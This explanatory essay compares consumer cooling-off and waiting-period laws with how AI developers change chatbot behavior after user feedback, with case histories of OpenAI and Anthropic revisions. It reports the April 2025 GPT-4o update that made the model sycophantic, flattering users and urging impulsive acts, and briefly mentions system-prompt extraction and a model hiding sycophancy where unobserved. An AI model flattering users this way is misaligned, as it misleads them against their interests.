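# Cooling-off rules in consumer law as a model for delaying changes to AI behavior

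## How a released chatbot is changed in response to its users

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after a decision during which a person can undo it, or that must pass before it takes effect. Consumer law often gives one to buyers who signed under pressure or bought goods unseen. Companies that build AI chatbots also act on first reactions when they change a chatbot's behavior in response to users, sometimes within days and for hundreds of millions of people at once. A developer could instead wait a set time between the reaction and the change. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for such a rule under that name, so the comparison has to draw on consumer law, the behavioral economics behind it, and the record of how AI developers have responded to users' complaints and praise.

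A chatbot keeps changing after its release. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to reply to what users type. OpenAI keeps altering the model while people use it, often without changing its name. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company counted five major updates in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Such a change to a released model is a behavior revision, whether the developer retrains the model, gives it new instructions or replaces it with another.

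### How reactions reach the developer

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Sometimes they see two answers to the same question side by side and pick the one they prefer. Both kinds of feedback take a second or two to give and usually record an opinion formed right after reading.

An A/B test collects such clicks more systematically. The developer gives a new version of the model to a small group of users, leaves the others on the old version, and compares the two groups. OpenAI runs one when a candidate model already looks like an improvement and has been through safety checks, and it compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The test can show that users prefer a version without showing why. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that users "tend to prefer" an updated GPT-4o, but that it could not yet specify how the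 answers differed.

Companies can collect usage data without asking users for their opinions. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spends working before it answers, explaining that "we observed users prefer faster responses". The company said such adjustments were part of continuing experiments to balance speed against quality. Users can judge the speed of an answer more easily than its quality when they receive it.

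Users also complain publicly on Reddit, on X and in the press. These complaints come from people who care enough to write, so they are a poor sample of all users, but a developer can learn from them about problems that its own measures miss. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that small changes in tone are enough to prompt complaints.

### What the developer can change

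Training makes the deepest changes to a chatbot. OpenAI takes a model trained on general text, tunes it on examples of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may measure correctness, safety, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Another may use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to measure whether users like the answer, so these ratings can change the model itself.

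A modest change in the weights on these signals can train a chatbot to flatter users, even if nobody decided that it should. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If ratings carry 30 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 6.8 to 6.2. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4. The two answers tie at 37.5 percent.

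Developers can also change a chatbot without retraining it by editing its system prompt. This is a block of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. On January 22, 2026, for instance, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational.

The developer can also roll the model back to an earlier version, either in response to user reactions or for other reasons. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Finally, the developer can replace the model, which changes everything about its manner at once.

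### Momentary and reflective preferences

Someone might finish a cover letter late at night and ask a chatbot for an opinion. The chatbot calls the letter outstanding, and the pleased applicant clicks thumbs-up and sends it. Three weeks later, the applicant has no interview, and a friend points out that the letter never mentions the job. The applicant now wishes the chatbot had been blunter.

The click expressed a momentary preference, which is what a person wants or approves of when reacting. The later wish is closer to a reflective preference, which is what a person would endorse after time, information and thought. The two often agree. For example, a user who marks down a wrong answer to a sum will still think it wrong next month. But a thumbs rating captures only the momentary preference. When the two differ, a developer who trains on the ratings moves the model toward the momentary preference,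 which is a mistake if the aim is to give people what they want on reflection.

### April 2025: the update that flattered

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o drew public attention to the difference between liking an answer and being well served by it. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more likely to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI said the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

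The update combined several changes, among them better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs ratings. Before launch, the company's offline tests looked good, and the small group in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk with each candidate before release reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the company's deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it went with the users. Events then moved quickly:

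- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began the rollout and completed it the next day. In its release note it mentioned "subtle changes" to the way the model responded and left the new reward signal out.
- April 26 and 27: Staff monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage.
- Monday, April 28: OpenAI started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours.
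- Friday, May 2: The company published its longer explanation and called the launch "the wrong call".

Users had filled social media with examples of ChatGPT's flattery. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) wrote that she enjoyed its praise for her outlines until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. She also reported a hacker's claim to have extracted the system prompt before and after the fix. By that account, the prompt first contained an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and later one to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned Goldman that such an instruction might only teach a model to avoid sycophancy where people would notice it.

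How much the thumbs ratings contributed is less certain than popular retellings suggest. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. The company published no experiment separating these causes.

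OpenAI launched the update because of quick approval from a few users, then withdrew it when many users soon disliked it. A waiting period for every response to user reactions would have delayed both the mistaken update and its withdrawal.

### August 2025 to February 2026: GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

Three months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from the ChatGPT app. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no transition period, and that accounts lost the old models once they received GPT-5. Outside programmers could still use those models through the API, the interface that connects other software to OpenAI's models.

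Some users had lost a working routine. Others had lost something more like company. In Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the newsletter quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. ChatGPT then had some 700 million weekly users. The dates run as follows:

- August 7, 2025: GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.
- August 8: At about noon Pacific time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan.
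- August 8 and 9: The model reappeared for some accounts behind a setting for legacy models, according to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*.
- August 12: OpenAI put it back in the model menu by default for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.
- January 29, 2026: OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT.
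- February 13, 2026: It did so, after 15 days' notice.

OpenAI's promise to restore the model dates from August 8. Willison copied Altman's Reddit message into his post six minutes after it appeared that day, and MacRumors (2025) reported the news the same day. Platformer dates the promise to Sunday, August 10, when Altman may have repeated it. The fuller return on August 12 was a separate step. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that subscribers no longer had to switch on a legacy setting to find the model. OpenAI thus took about one day to promise the model's return and five to restore it fully.

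Some of the first day's anger was about a fault that OpenAI was already repairing. In another post of August 8, which Willison (2025) also preserved, Altman explained that the component that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a question had been broken for much of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" than it was. Other critics objected to GPT-5's manner or to the lack of warning, which the repair would not have changed. Altman conceded that removing the old models so suddenly was a mistake, and he later made the blunter admission reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025).

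The few days of protest in August brought GPT-4o back only temporarily, but they also led to a lasting change in the personality of later models. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that some paying users had asked for more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that this feedback "directly shaped" the next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users got controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

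OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated that this could be about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The percentage is hard to interpret as a measure of preference because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If the company counted all users, most of them may have been unable to choose it.

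GPT-4o had by then spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default, according to Wu's study of the protest, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Some business and education customers kept it inside customized chatbots until April 3, 2026, under the terms in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The campaign to save it was still running in October, when its supporters faced the shutdown of the oldest API version, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

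### Reversals since then

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI undid another part of the GPT-5 launch by ending the automatic routing of harder questions to a slower reasoning model for free users and those on its cheapest plan. The headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* blamed a habit of treating faster as better, and argued that OpenAI should have educated its users instead. If that explanation is right, OpenAI acted on its users' momentary preference for speed rather than their reflective preference for good answers.

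*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reversed a decision about the same trade-off in 2026. In February the company had set Claude Code, its programming tool, to high reasoning effort by default. Users complained that the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen, and on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and on April 7 it restored the higher default, 34 days after lowering it.

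On April 16, after weeks of internal testing had found no problems, the company also added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Broader tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. It has since promised "soak periods" and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less intelligent. This is the closest of these responses to a waiting period, although the delay is for testing the change, not for letting users' feelings settle.

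In the most recent case, some ChatGPT users complained in September 2026 that the chatbot opened nearly every reply with their name, and OpenAI told the model to use names less. After GPT-6.2 was released in late November, users complained that ChatGPT would not use their names at all, and in December an OpenAI employee announced a fix and admitted that the company had "overcorrected" (Keverenge, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, 2026). Complaints do not always change OpenAI's plans, at least not immediately. The company plans to retire GPT-5.6 on December 23, 2026 (Qué!, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, 2026), although the model's admirers call its replacement inferior (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

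The Claude Code and name episodes may not show users changing their minds. The people who disliked slow answers in February may not be the ones who disliked weaker answers in March, and users who liked hearing their names had no reason to write in until the chatbot stopped using them. Delay alone would not have brought this second group forward, because they were complaining about the change itself. The job applicant, by contrast, held two views at different times, and a developer who acts at once hears only the first. Should a developer have to wait before acting on such reactions, as the law requires for some contracts?

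## What cooling-off laws provide

Most cooling-off laws give the buyer a withdrawal right. The contract binds both sides as soon as the buyer signs, but for some days afterwards the buyer can cancel it without giving a reason. A few laws instead impose a waiting period, during which either the seller or lender cannot carry out the contract or the customer cannot accept the offer. Only a waiting period would have kept OpenAI from acting within a day on the protests over GPT-4o.

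### The American rule on doorstep sales

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, issued its Cooling-Off Rule in October 1972 after complaints about door-to-door salesmen. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) lists the five abuses the agency found in 1972. Salesmen deceived people to get inside, applied high pressure, misrepresented the product, charged high prices for poor goods, and were a nuisance simply by turning up uninvited.

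A right to cancel within a few days remedies some of these abuses better than others. The pressure ends when the salesman leaves, and a buyer can look up a fair price by the next afternoon. But a buyer may take years to discover that a claim about how long a vacuum cleaner will last was false, and a refund doesn't make up for the nuisance of the visit.

The FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (1995) reproduces a comment from the Iowa attorney general's office describing the pressure on buyers. In the office's experience, door-to-door sellers usually pushed for a purchase on the day of the visit instead of giving people a day to think and then coming back. Sellers who rented hotel rooms or other temporary sites were often in town for only a day or two, and told people they had to buy before the seller left. A shop with a permanent address has more reason to deal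 fairly, and an unhappy customer can return to complain.

The FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* also covers many sales made elsewhere. It applies to goods and services for personal, family or household use when the seller solicits the sale in person and the buyer agrees to it away from the seller's permanent premises, such as in the buyer's home or workplace, a restaurant, a fairground or a student dormitory lounge. Buyers who invited the seller are normally still protected. The price, including interest and service charges, must be at least $25 for a sale in the buyer's home and $130 for a sale anywhere else.

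The second threshold dates from 2015. The FTC had proposed raising the original $25 threshold to $130 for every sale, because consumer prices had risen roughly fivefold between 1972 and 2010. Of the 33 comments it received, 28 opposed the increase, by Commissioner Julie Brill's count. Many described aggressive selling in people's homes, and a few suggested that some buyers sign just to make the salesman leave. The agency kept the $25 threshold for home sales and raised it elsewhere to spare souvenir vendors and farmers' market stalls some paperwork, though Brill doubted that the record justified even this narrower increase.

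The government's continuously updated online text of the rule's main section, eCFR's *The Rule*, sets out how a cancellation works:

- **At the sale:** The seller gives the buyer a copy of the contract or a receipt, in the language of the sales talk. It carries a notice of the right to cancel in bold type of at least 10 points. The seller also hands over two copies of a cancellation form, with the deadline already filled in, and tells the buyer about the right out loud.
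- **Within three business days:** The buyer can cancel by mailing or delivering the form or any other written notice. Saturdays count as business days but Sundays and federal holidays do not, so someone who signs on a Friday normally has until midnight on Tuesday.
- **Within ten business days of receiving the notice:** The seller refunds every payment, returns anything the buyer traded in, cancels any promissory note, and tells the buyer whether it will collect the goods or abandon them.
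- **Within 20 days of the date on the notice:** The seller collects the goods, which the buyer must make available at home in substantially the condition in which they arrived. If the seller does not come, the buyer may keep them or throw them away.

The seller bears nearly all the cost of a cancellation. The buyer pays no penalty, and if the buyer agrees to ship the goods back, the seller bears the expense and risk. The buyer does have to notice the deadline and cancel in writing before it passes. Nolo's *Can I Cancel a Contract Within Three Days of Signing It?* recommends certified mail, which gives the buyer proof of the date.

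Sellers cannot use the contract to remove a buyer's right to cancel. The Direct Selling Association, a trade group, asked the FTC to let companies substitute their own return policies, which it said were often more generous. The FTC refused, reasoning that without a federal minimum, the right to cancel could itself become something to negotiate in a high-pressure sale.

The rule does have exceptions, and most of them fit the concern with pressure and surprise:

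- The buyer had already negotiated the deal at the seller's permanent shop.
- The buyer and seller dealt entirely by mail or telephone. The FTC reads this exception as covering purely online sales too.
- The buyer asked for a visit to repair or maintain personal property. If the repairer then sells anything beyond the necessary parts and labor, the rule covers the extra sale.
- The buyer contacted the seller about an immediate personal emergency and waived the right in a signed, handwritten statement describing it.
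- The sale concerns real estate, insurance, or securities from a registered broker.
- The seller is a vehicle dealer with a permanent place of business who sells at an auction or tent sale, or is selling arts and crafts at a fair.

A final exception covers contracts that a separate federal law on home-secured loans already lets the customer cancel.

The rule prohibits sellers from failing to give the notice, misrepresenting the right or refusing a valid cancellation. Each is an unfair and deceptive practice, which the federal government can take to court. Buyers cannot sue under the federal rule and have to rely on state law. According to Brill, every state except Washington had its own cooling-off rules in 2015, as did the District of Columbia. The common American period is three days, though Alaska gives five. Sovern (2014) notes in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* that federal statutes,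 state statutes and federal regulations all use the three-day period.

States have done most of the enforcement. Brill noted in 2015 that the FTC had last brought a case under the rule almost 15 years earlier. In 2026, a federal court ordered an operator of a timeshare exit scheme to pay $140 million. Timeshares are shared rights to use a holiday property, and the scheme charged owners, mostly older people, to get out of them. According to the FTC (2026), the operators made buyers sign contracts and told them they could not cancel. Individual buyers paid between $5,000 and more than $80,000, according to the Justice Department. The judgment also rested on other deceptions and on Wisconsin law, so the amount does not show what breaking the Cooling-Off Rule alone would cost. The case does show a weakness in any right that the customer must exercise, because the person best placed to explain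 the right may profit from hiding it.

The FTC may still change the Cooling-Off Rule. It reviews its rules on a ten-year cycle, and its *Regulatory Review Schedule* (2023) scheduled this rule's review to start in 2023. The agency's list of rule reviews includes the rule but links no notice or request for comments for it, although it links such documents for neighboring rules. In August 2026, the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* included the rule among current rulemakings likely to have some effect on small businesses but described no proposed change.

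### The European withdrawal right

European Union law gives buyers more time and covers far more purchases. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 (Directive 2011/83/EU), which member states had to write into their national law, gives buyers fourteen days to withdraw from off-premises and distance contracts. Off-premises contracts are roughly the sales that the American rule covers, and distance contracts are those made by mail, telephone or internet without the parties meeting. Member states may exempt off-premises contracts worth up to 50 euros.

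The two kinds of contract get the same right for different reasons. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, justify the right for off-premises sales by surprise and psychological pressure, whether or not the consumer asked for the visit, and for distance sales by the buyer's inability to see the goods beforehand. An online shopper may have compared kettles for a week without any pressure and still not know how heavy the chosen one is, while a doorstep buyer may have held the kettle and needed only some time alone. The EU once dealt with these problems in separate directives, one from 1985 on doorstep selling and one from 1997 on distance selling.

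If the trouble is pressure, time should start to run when the salesperson leaves. If the trouble is unseen goods, it should start when the goods arrive. Article 9 generally uses the arrival of the goods for both kinds of sale:

- **Goods:** The fourteen days run from the day the buyer takes possession. If the trader delivers one order in several parcels, they run from the last.
- **Services:** They run from the day of the contract.
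- **Digital content without a physical medium, such as a download:** They also run from the day of the contract.

If a salesperson takes an order for a vacuum cleaner on a Monday evening and the machine arrives three weeks later, the right to cancel in the United States ends on Thursday of the first week, before the buyer can try the machine. In the EU, it lasts until two weeks after delivery. A 2019 amending directive also lets member states extend the period to 30 days for unsolicited home visits and for sales excursions, which are outings that traders organize to sell to the passengers.

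#### When the trader keeps quiet

If a trader in the EU fails to tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, Article 10 extends the withdrawal period by twelve months. If the trader supplies the information during those months, the buyer has fourteen days from receiving it to withdraw. The FTC rule treats the same failure as an offense but does not extend the buyer's deadline.

In *Heininger*, a 2001 case about a loan contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that a country could not end the doorstep withdrawal right after one year if nobody had told the customer about it. The 2011 directive's twelve-month limit now gives traders an end date even in such cases, though a late withdrawal can still cost them heavily. In 2023 the same court decided C-97/22, a German case in which a firm had rewired a customer's house under an off-premises contract without telling him about the right. He withdrew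 after the firm had finished the work, and the court ruled that he owed nothing for it.

#### Who pays when a buyer withdraws

A buyer withdraws by sending the trader any clear statement, or a standard form, before the period ends. The trader must then refund the price and the cost of standard delivery within fourteen days, though it may withhold the refund until it receives the goods or proof that the buyer has sent them. If the buyer chose express delivery, the trader does not have to refund the extra charge.

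The buyer also has fourteen days to send the goods back and normally pays for the return. The trader pays if it agreed to, or if it failed to warn the buyer about this cost. If the trader delivered the goods to the buyer's home at the time an off-premises contract was made, it must also collect them at its own expense if they are too bulky for ordinary post. European buyers therefore often pay to withdraw, whereas the American rule makes the seller pay for transport.

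Under Article 14, a buyer may test the goods for free but must pay for any loss of value from handling them more than is necessary to establish their nature, characteristics and functioning. The drafters had in mind a shop, where a customer may try on a jacket but not wear it to an event. A buyer who returns a worn jacket keeps the right to withdraw but may get a smaller refund. If the trader never explained the withdrawal right, the buyer owes nothing for the wear.

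A customer who expressly asks for a service to begin within the fourteen-day cooling-off period and then withdraws pays for the share already provided. For example, withdrawing from a 30-day, 20-euro subscription after six days would cost 4 euros. A customer who never asked for an early start pays nothing.

#### The exceptions

Article 16 removes the right where a return would leave the trader with something it could not sell again, or would let the buyer speculate at the trader's expense. The main exceptions are:

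- goods made to the buyer's specifications, and goods that spoil quickly;
- sealed goods unsuitable for return for health or hygiene reasons, and sealed recordings or software, once the buyer has opened them;
- goods and services whose price follows financial markets outside the trader's control;
- hotel rooms, car rental, catering and leisure services for a specific date, because the trader has set capacity aside;
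- urgent repairs for which the customer specifically called the trader out;
- services that the trader has fully performed with the customer's prior consent.

The Court of Justice has read some of these exceptions narrowly. In *slewo* (2019), it ruled that someone who bought a mattress online could return it after removing its protective film. The court reasoned that the seller could clean the mattress and resell it, much as a shop can sell a garment that somebody has tried on.

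Digital content has its own exception, because a buyer cannot return a film after watching it. The right to withdraw ends when the trader begins to supply the content, but for paid content this applies only if the buyer has expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that this ends the right, and the trader has confirmed both. If any of these steps is missing, the buyer can still withdraw and pays nothing for what the trader has supplied. Many online shops collect the agreement and the acknowledgment with a single checkbox. A buyer eager to start the film gives up the reflection period just when it might have been useful, though the sum at stake is usually small.

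A digital service, such as online storage, is different because the trader stays involved for as long as the contract lasts. The rules for services therefore apply, so the customer can withdraw within fourteen days and pay for the days used. EU law has separate rules on how a trader may alter such a service later.

#### The withdrawal button

The EU has made the right to withdraw easier to use. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 deals mainly with financial services that consumers buy at a distance, but it also adds Article 11a to the Consumer Rights Directive. From June 19, 2026, traders that conclude contracts through a website or app must offer a withdrawal function there when the customer has a right to withdraw. They must label it "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, display it prominently, and keep it available throughout the withdrawal period.

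The customer gives a name, identifies the contract and says where to send the confirmation, then presses a second button to confirm. The trader must acknowledge the withdrawal without undue delay and record its date and time. The second press guards against accidental withdrawals, and the process still takes far less effort than a letter. The FTC rule has no equivalent of this European procedure because it does not cover purely online sales, so an American who buys a coat online depends on the shop's return policy or state law.

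### Loans that put the home at risk

Neither the FTC rule nor the EU directive generally stops a seller from starting work during the cooling-off period. The directive forbids member states from banning this, but they may keep existing national laws that stop a seller from collecting payment for some days after an off-premises sale. France, for instance, bans sellers from taking payment for seven days.

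The US Truth in Lending Act goes further. It gives borrowers a right to rescind (cancel and undo) certain loans secured by their main home (15 U.S.C. § 1635). The right covers many home equity loans and refinancings with a new lender, as well as home improvements that a contractor sells on credit secured by a claim on the house. It does not cover the original loan used to buy the home.

The borrower can rescind the loan until midnight of the third business day after the last of three events: signing the loan, receiving the notice of the right to rescind, and receiving the required disclosures of the loan's cost. If the lender never supplies the notice or the disclosures, the right can last up to three years or until the borrower sells the home, whichever comes first.

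During the three days, the lender may not pay out the money, except into escrow, where a third party holds it. FindLaw explains that a contractor may not deliver materials or begin work. Before going ahead, the lender must also satisfy itself that the borrower has not rescinded, because a letter mailed just before midnight on the third day may still be in the mail.

A borrower who wants to rescind must do so in writing. The claim on the home then ends, the borrower owes no finance charge, and the lender has 20 days to return any money or property the borrower handed over. Because the loan has not been paid out and no renovation has begun, the two sides have little to undo. Congress accepted a short delay for every borrower in a situation where a mistake could cost someone a house and would be hard to reverse.

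The law lets a borrower with a genuine personal financial emergency waive the waiting period by signing and dating a statement that describes the emergency. Lenders may not use preprinted waiver forms, which keeps waivers from becoming a routine part of the paperwork.

### Mortgage offers that the borrower cannot yet accept

Some mortgage laws put the delay before the contract. The EU's 2014 Mortgage Credit Directive (2014/17/EU) requires member states to give borrowers at least seven days to compare offers and consider the consequences. Each state can provide this time as a reflection period before the contract, a right to withdraw after it, or a combination of the two.

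The basic version of a reflection period binds only the lender, who must keep the offer open while the borrower may accept at any time. The United Kingdom adopted this version while it was an EU member. It lets a borrower who has already compared lenders sign on the first day, but it also lets a borrower sign that day under pressure from a broker.

The directive also lets countries bar acceptance for up to the first ten days, and France uses that option. A French lender must keep a mortgage offer open for at least 30 days, and the borrower cannot accept it until ten days after receiving it. The rule is mandatory, so the borrower and lender cannot agree to skip the wait. The borrower still has about 20 days afterward to accept on unchanged terms.

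American law has a shorter delay of the same kind. For most mortgages, the borrower must receive a final statement of the loan's terms, the Closing Disclosure, at least three business days before signing. If the lender then changes the type of loan, adds a penalty for early repayment or lets the annual percentage rate move beyond a set tolerance, it must issue a corrected statement and a new three-day wait begins. Smaller corrections do not restart the wait, so regulators had to decide which changes were big enough that borrowers would need time to reconsider.

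### One doorstep purchase under each design

A salesperson visits a homeowner on a Monday and offers to replace her windows for $9,000. She likes him and the house is drafty, so she says yes. On Wednesday a neighbor tells her that another firm fitted the same windows for $6,000.

If she pays by check, the FTC rule applies. She has a binding contract from Monday evening, and the firm may cash the check and start work on Tuesday. She can cancel until midnight on Thursday, but by Wednesday the firm may have thrown out some of her old windows, and a refund would not bring them back. A careful firm would wait until Friday to start, since it would have to refund her if she canceled.

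Now suppose the firm offers to let her pay over ten years, with interest and a claim on her house as security. The Truth in Lending Act then covers the purchase instead of the FTC rule. If she received the notice and the cost disclosures on Monday, her deadline is still Thursday at midnight, but the firm cannot start work on the windows before then, so her old windows are still in place when she hears her neighbor's news.

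Mortgage laws don't cover windows, but a legislature could write a rule for doorstep sales based on the French one. On Monday, the salesperson could only leave a written offer, which the customer could not accept for ten days. She would not need to do anything after Wednesday to avoid the purchase.

| | Buyer can undo a binding contract | Seller must wait to perform | Buyer must wait to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
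| Legal model | FTC rule; EU withdrawal right | US right to rescind home-secured loans | French mortgage offers |
| Her position on Monday night | Bound, and work may start | Bound, but work may not start | Not bound |
| Who must act | She must, to cancel | She must, to cancel | She must, to buy |
| If nobody acts | The sale stands | The sale stands and work starts after three business days | The offer lapses and there is no sale |
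| Who bears the cost of waiting | Nobody has to wait | Every buyer waits three business days, and so does the firm | Every buyer waits ten days, and the firm holds its price |
| Who bears the cost of a change of mind | Mostly the seller in the US; in the EU the buyer often pays for the return | Mostly the seller, with little to undo | Nobody, beyond the effort already spent on the offer |

These designs differ more in what happens when the consumer does nothing than in how many days they allow. Under the FTC rule and the Truth in Lending Act, a homeowner who regrets the purchase but never writes to cancel has still bought the windows. Under the French model, she doesn't get the windows unless she replies. This protects her if the price was bad, but it also means she could miss out on windows she wanted at a good price because she forgot to reply.

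The designs also differ in how they affect buyers who don't change their minds. A withdrawal right barely affects them directly, although sellers may raise prices to cover cancellations. A waiting period makes them wait for something they will still want. That delay is easier to justify when many other people would change their minds, or when acting too soon does damage that a refund cannot repair.

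Urgent needs are the hardest case for a compulsory wait. If a storm had broken the windows, the homeowner could call a firm that evening and waive her rights under the FTC rule in a handwritten statement. In the EU, the exception for urgent repairs would apply. A strict ten-day bar on acceptance would delay the repair unless the law included an exception for emergencies.

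## The case for waiting before acting on a reaction

Mandatory waits inconvenience people who already know what they want, so anyone defending such a rule has to show that it helps other people enough to make up for this. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2003) sets out a way to weigh the benefit to one group against the inconvenience to the other. It is addressed partly to readers who distrust government interference in private choices.

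The paper begins with two familiar reasons for regulation. The state may tax the rich to give to the poor, or it may tax everyone to fund things that benefit everyone, even though each person would do better if she alone were exempt. A paternalistic rule, by contrast, is meant to help the person it restricts. Economists have traditionally objected that people know their own interests best. Behavioral economists, who study predictable errors in people's choices, have weakened that objection, but a rule that protects people who make these errors also restricts people who don't.

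Camerer and colleagues propose looking for regulations that greatly help people who make errors and do little harm to those who do not. They call this approach asymmetric paternalism.

### The cost-benefit condition

Their condition for a worthwhile rule, with every term counted per consumer, is:

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + ΔΠ > 0

- p is the share of consumers who make the error.
- B is the average benefit of the rule to each of them.
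- C is the average cost of the rule to each of the other consumers.
- I is the cost of putting the rule into practice, such as printing notices and enforcing them.
- ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits, which is negative if firms lose money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gives people who buy water filters at the door three days to cancel. One buyer in ten signed by mistake, and the right to cancel is worth an average of $200 to each of these buyers, including those who never use it. Every other buyer loses $5 because sellers raise prices to cover cancellations. Notices and enforcement cost $3 per buyer, and sellers still lose $8 of profit per buyer. The net gain is $20 − $4.50 − $3 − $8, or $4.50 per buyer. If only one buyer in twenty signed by mistake, the rule would produce a net loss of $5.75 per buyer. It breaks even when just under 8 percent of buyers sign by mistake.

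The cost to everyone else matters as much as the number of mistakes. If the state instead made all buyers wait ten days for their filters, and the wait cost each satisfied buyer $15, the rule would produce a net loss of $4.50 per buyer even if one in ten had signed by mistake.

Including profits makes the test stricter. Part of the $200 is money the seller would otherwise have kept, and that part cancels out because it is a gain to buyers and an equal loss to sellers. The net benefit is the saving from not making and fitting filters that nobody wanted.

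A rule can pass this test without being asymmetric if it helps some people enormously but harms others a great deal. Asymmetric rules are easier to agree on, though. As C, I and the loss of profits approach zero, the condition holds for any p above zero, so people who disagree about how often consumers err can still support the same rule.

Camerer and colleagues discuss cooling-off periods as one of four kinds of rule that may qualify, along with default options, information requirements, and limits on what consumers may choose. Cooling-off periods are for decisions people make in a "hot" state, such as anger, infatuation or excitement about a new car. Someone who still wants the car a few days later can have it, after a short delay at most.

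### Why people misjudge what they will want

People in a hot state usually know that the feeling will pass. A hungry shopper is aware that she will be less hungry after dinner, and might be expected to allow for it. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people do allow for such changes, but not enough. Projection bias is this tendency to overestimate how far one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In its simplest form:

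ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here c is the thing consumed, s is the state the person will be in when she consumes it, and s′ is the state she is in now. The function u gives the value she actually gets, and ũ gives the value she predicts. The bias is measured by α, which is 0 if she predicts perfectly and 1 if she assumes she will always feel as she does now. Suppose a slice of cake would be worth 10 points to her now, while she is hungry, but will be worth only 2 after dinner. If α is 0.5, she expects it to be worth 6 after dinner, so she predicts a drop of 4 points when the actual drop will be 8.

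In one of the cleaner tests, which Loewenstein and colleagues report, Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The snack would also arrive at one of those two times. When it was due after lunch, 26 percent of the workers who had just eaten picked something like a Mars bar over fruit, compared with 42 percent of the hungry workers. When it was due in the late afternoon, 78 percent of the hungry workers did. The hungry workers had therefore allowed for being full later, but not enough. Inexperience is a poor explanation, since everyone has years of practice with hunger.

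People also misjudge slower changes. In one study, people who were not patients predicted that life on chronic dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0, as bad as death, to 1, perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. The two groups may have used the scale differently, but researchers who followed people waiting for a kidney transplant found the same pattern within individuals. Those who got a kidney were less happy a year later than they had predicted, and those who did not were happier than they had predicted.

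Noise is an awkward exception. People expect to get used to it, but some studies find that they become more irritated. Similarly, a chatbot's verbal habit that users barely notice in the first week could irritate them by the tenth.

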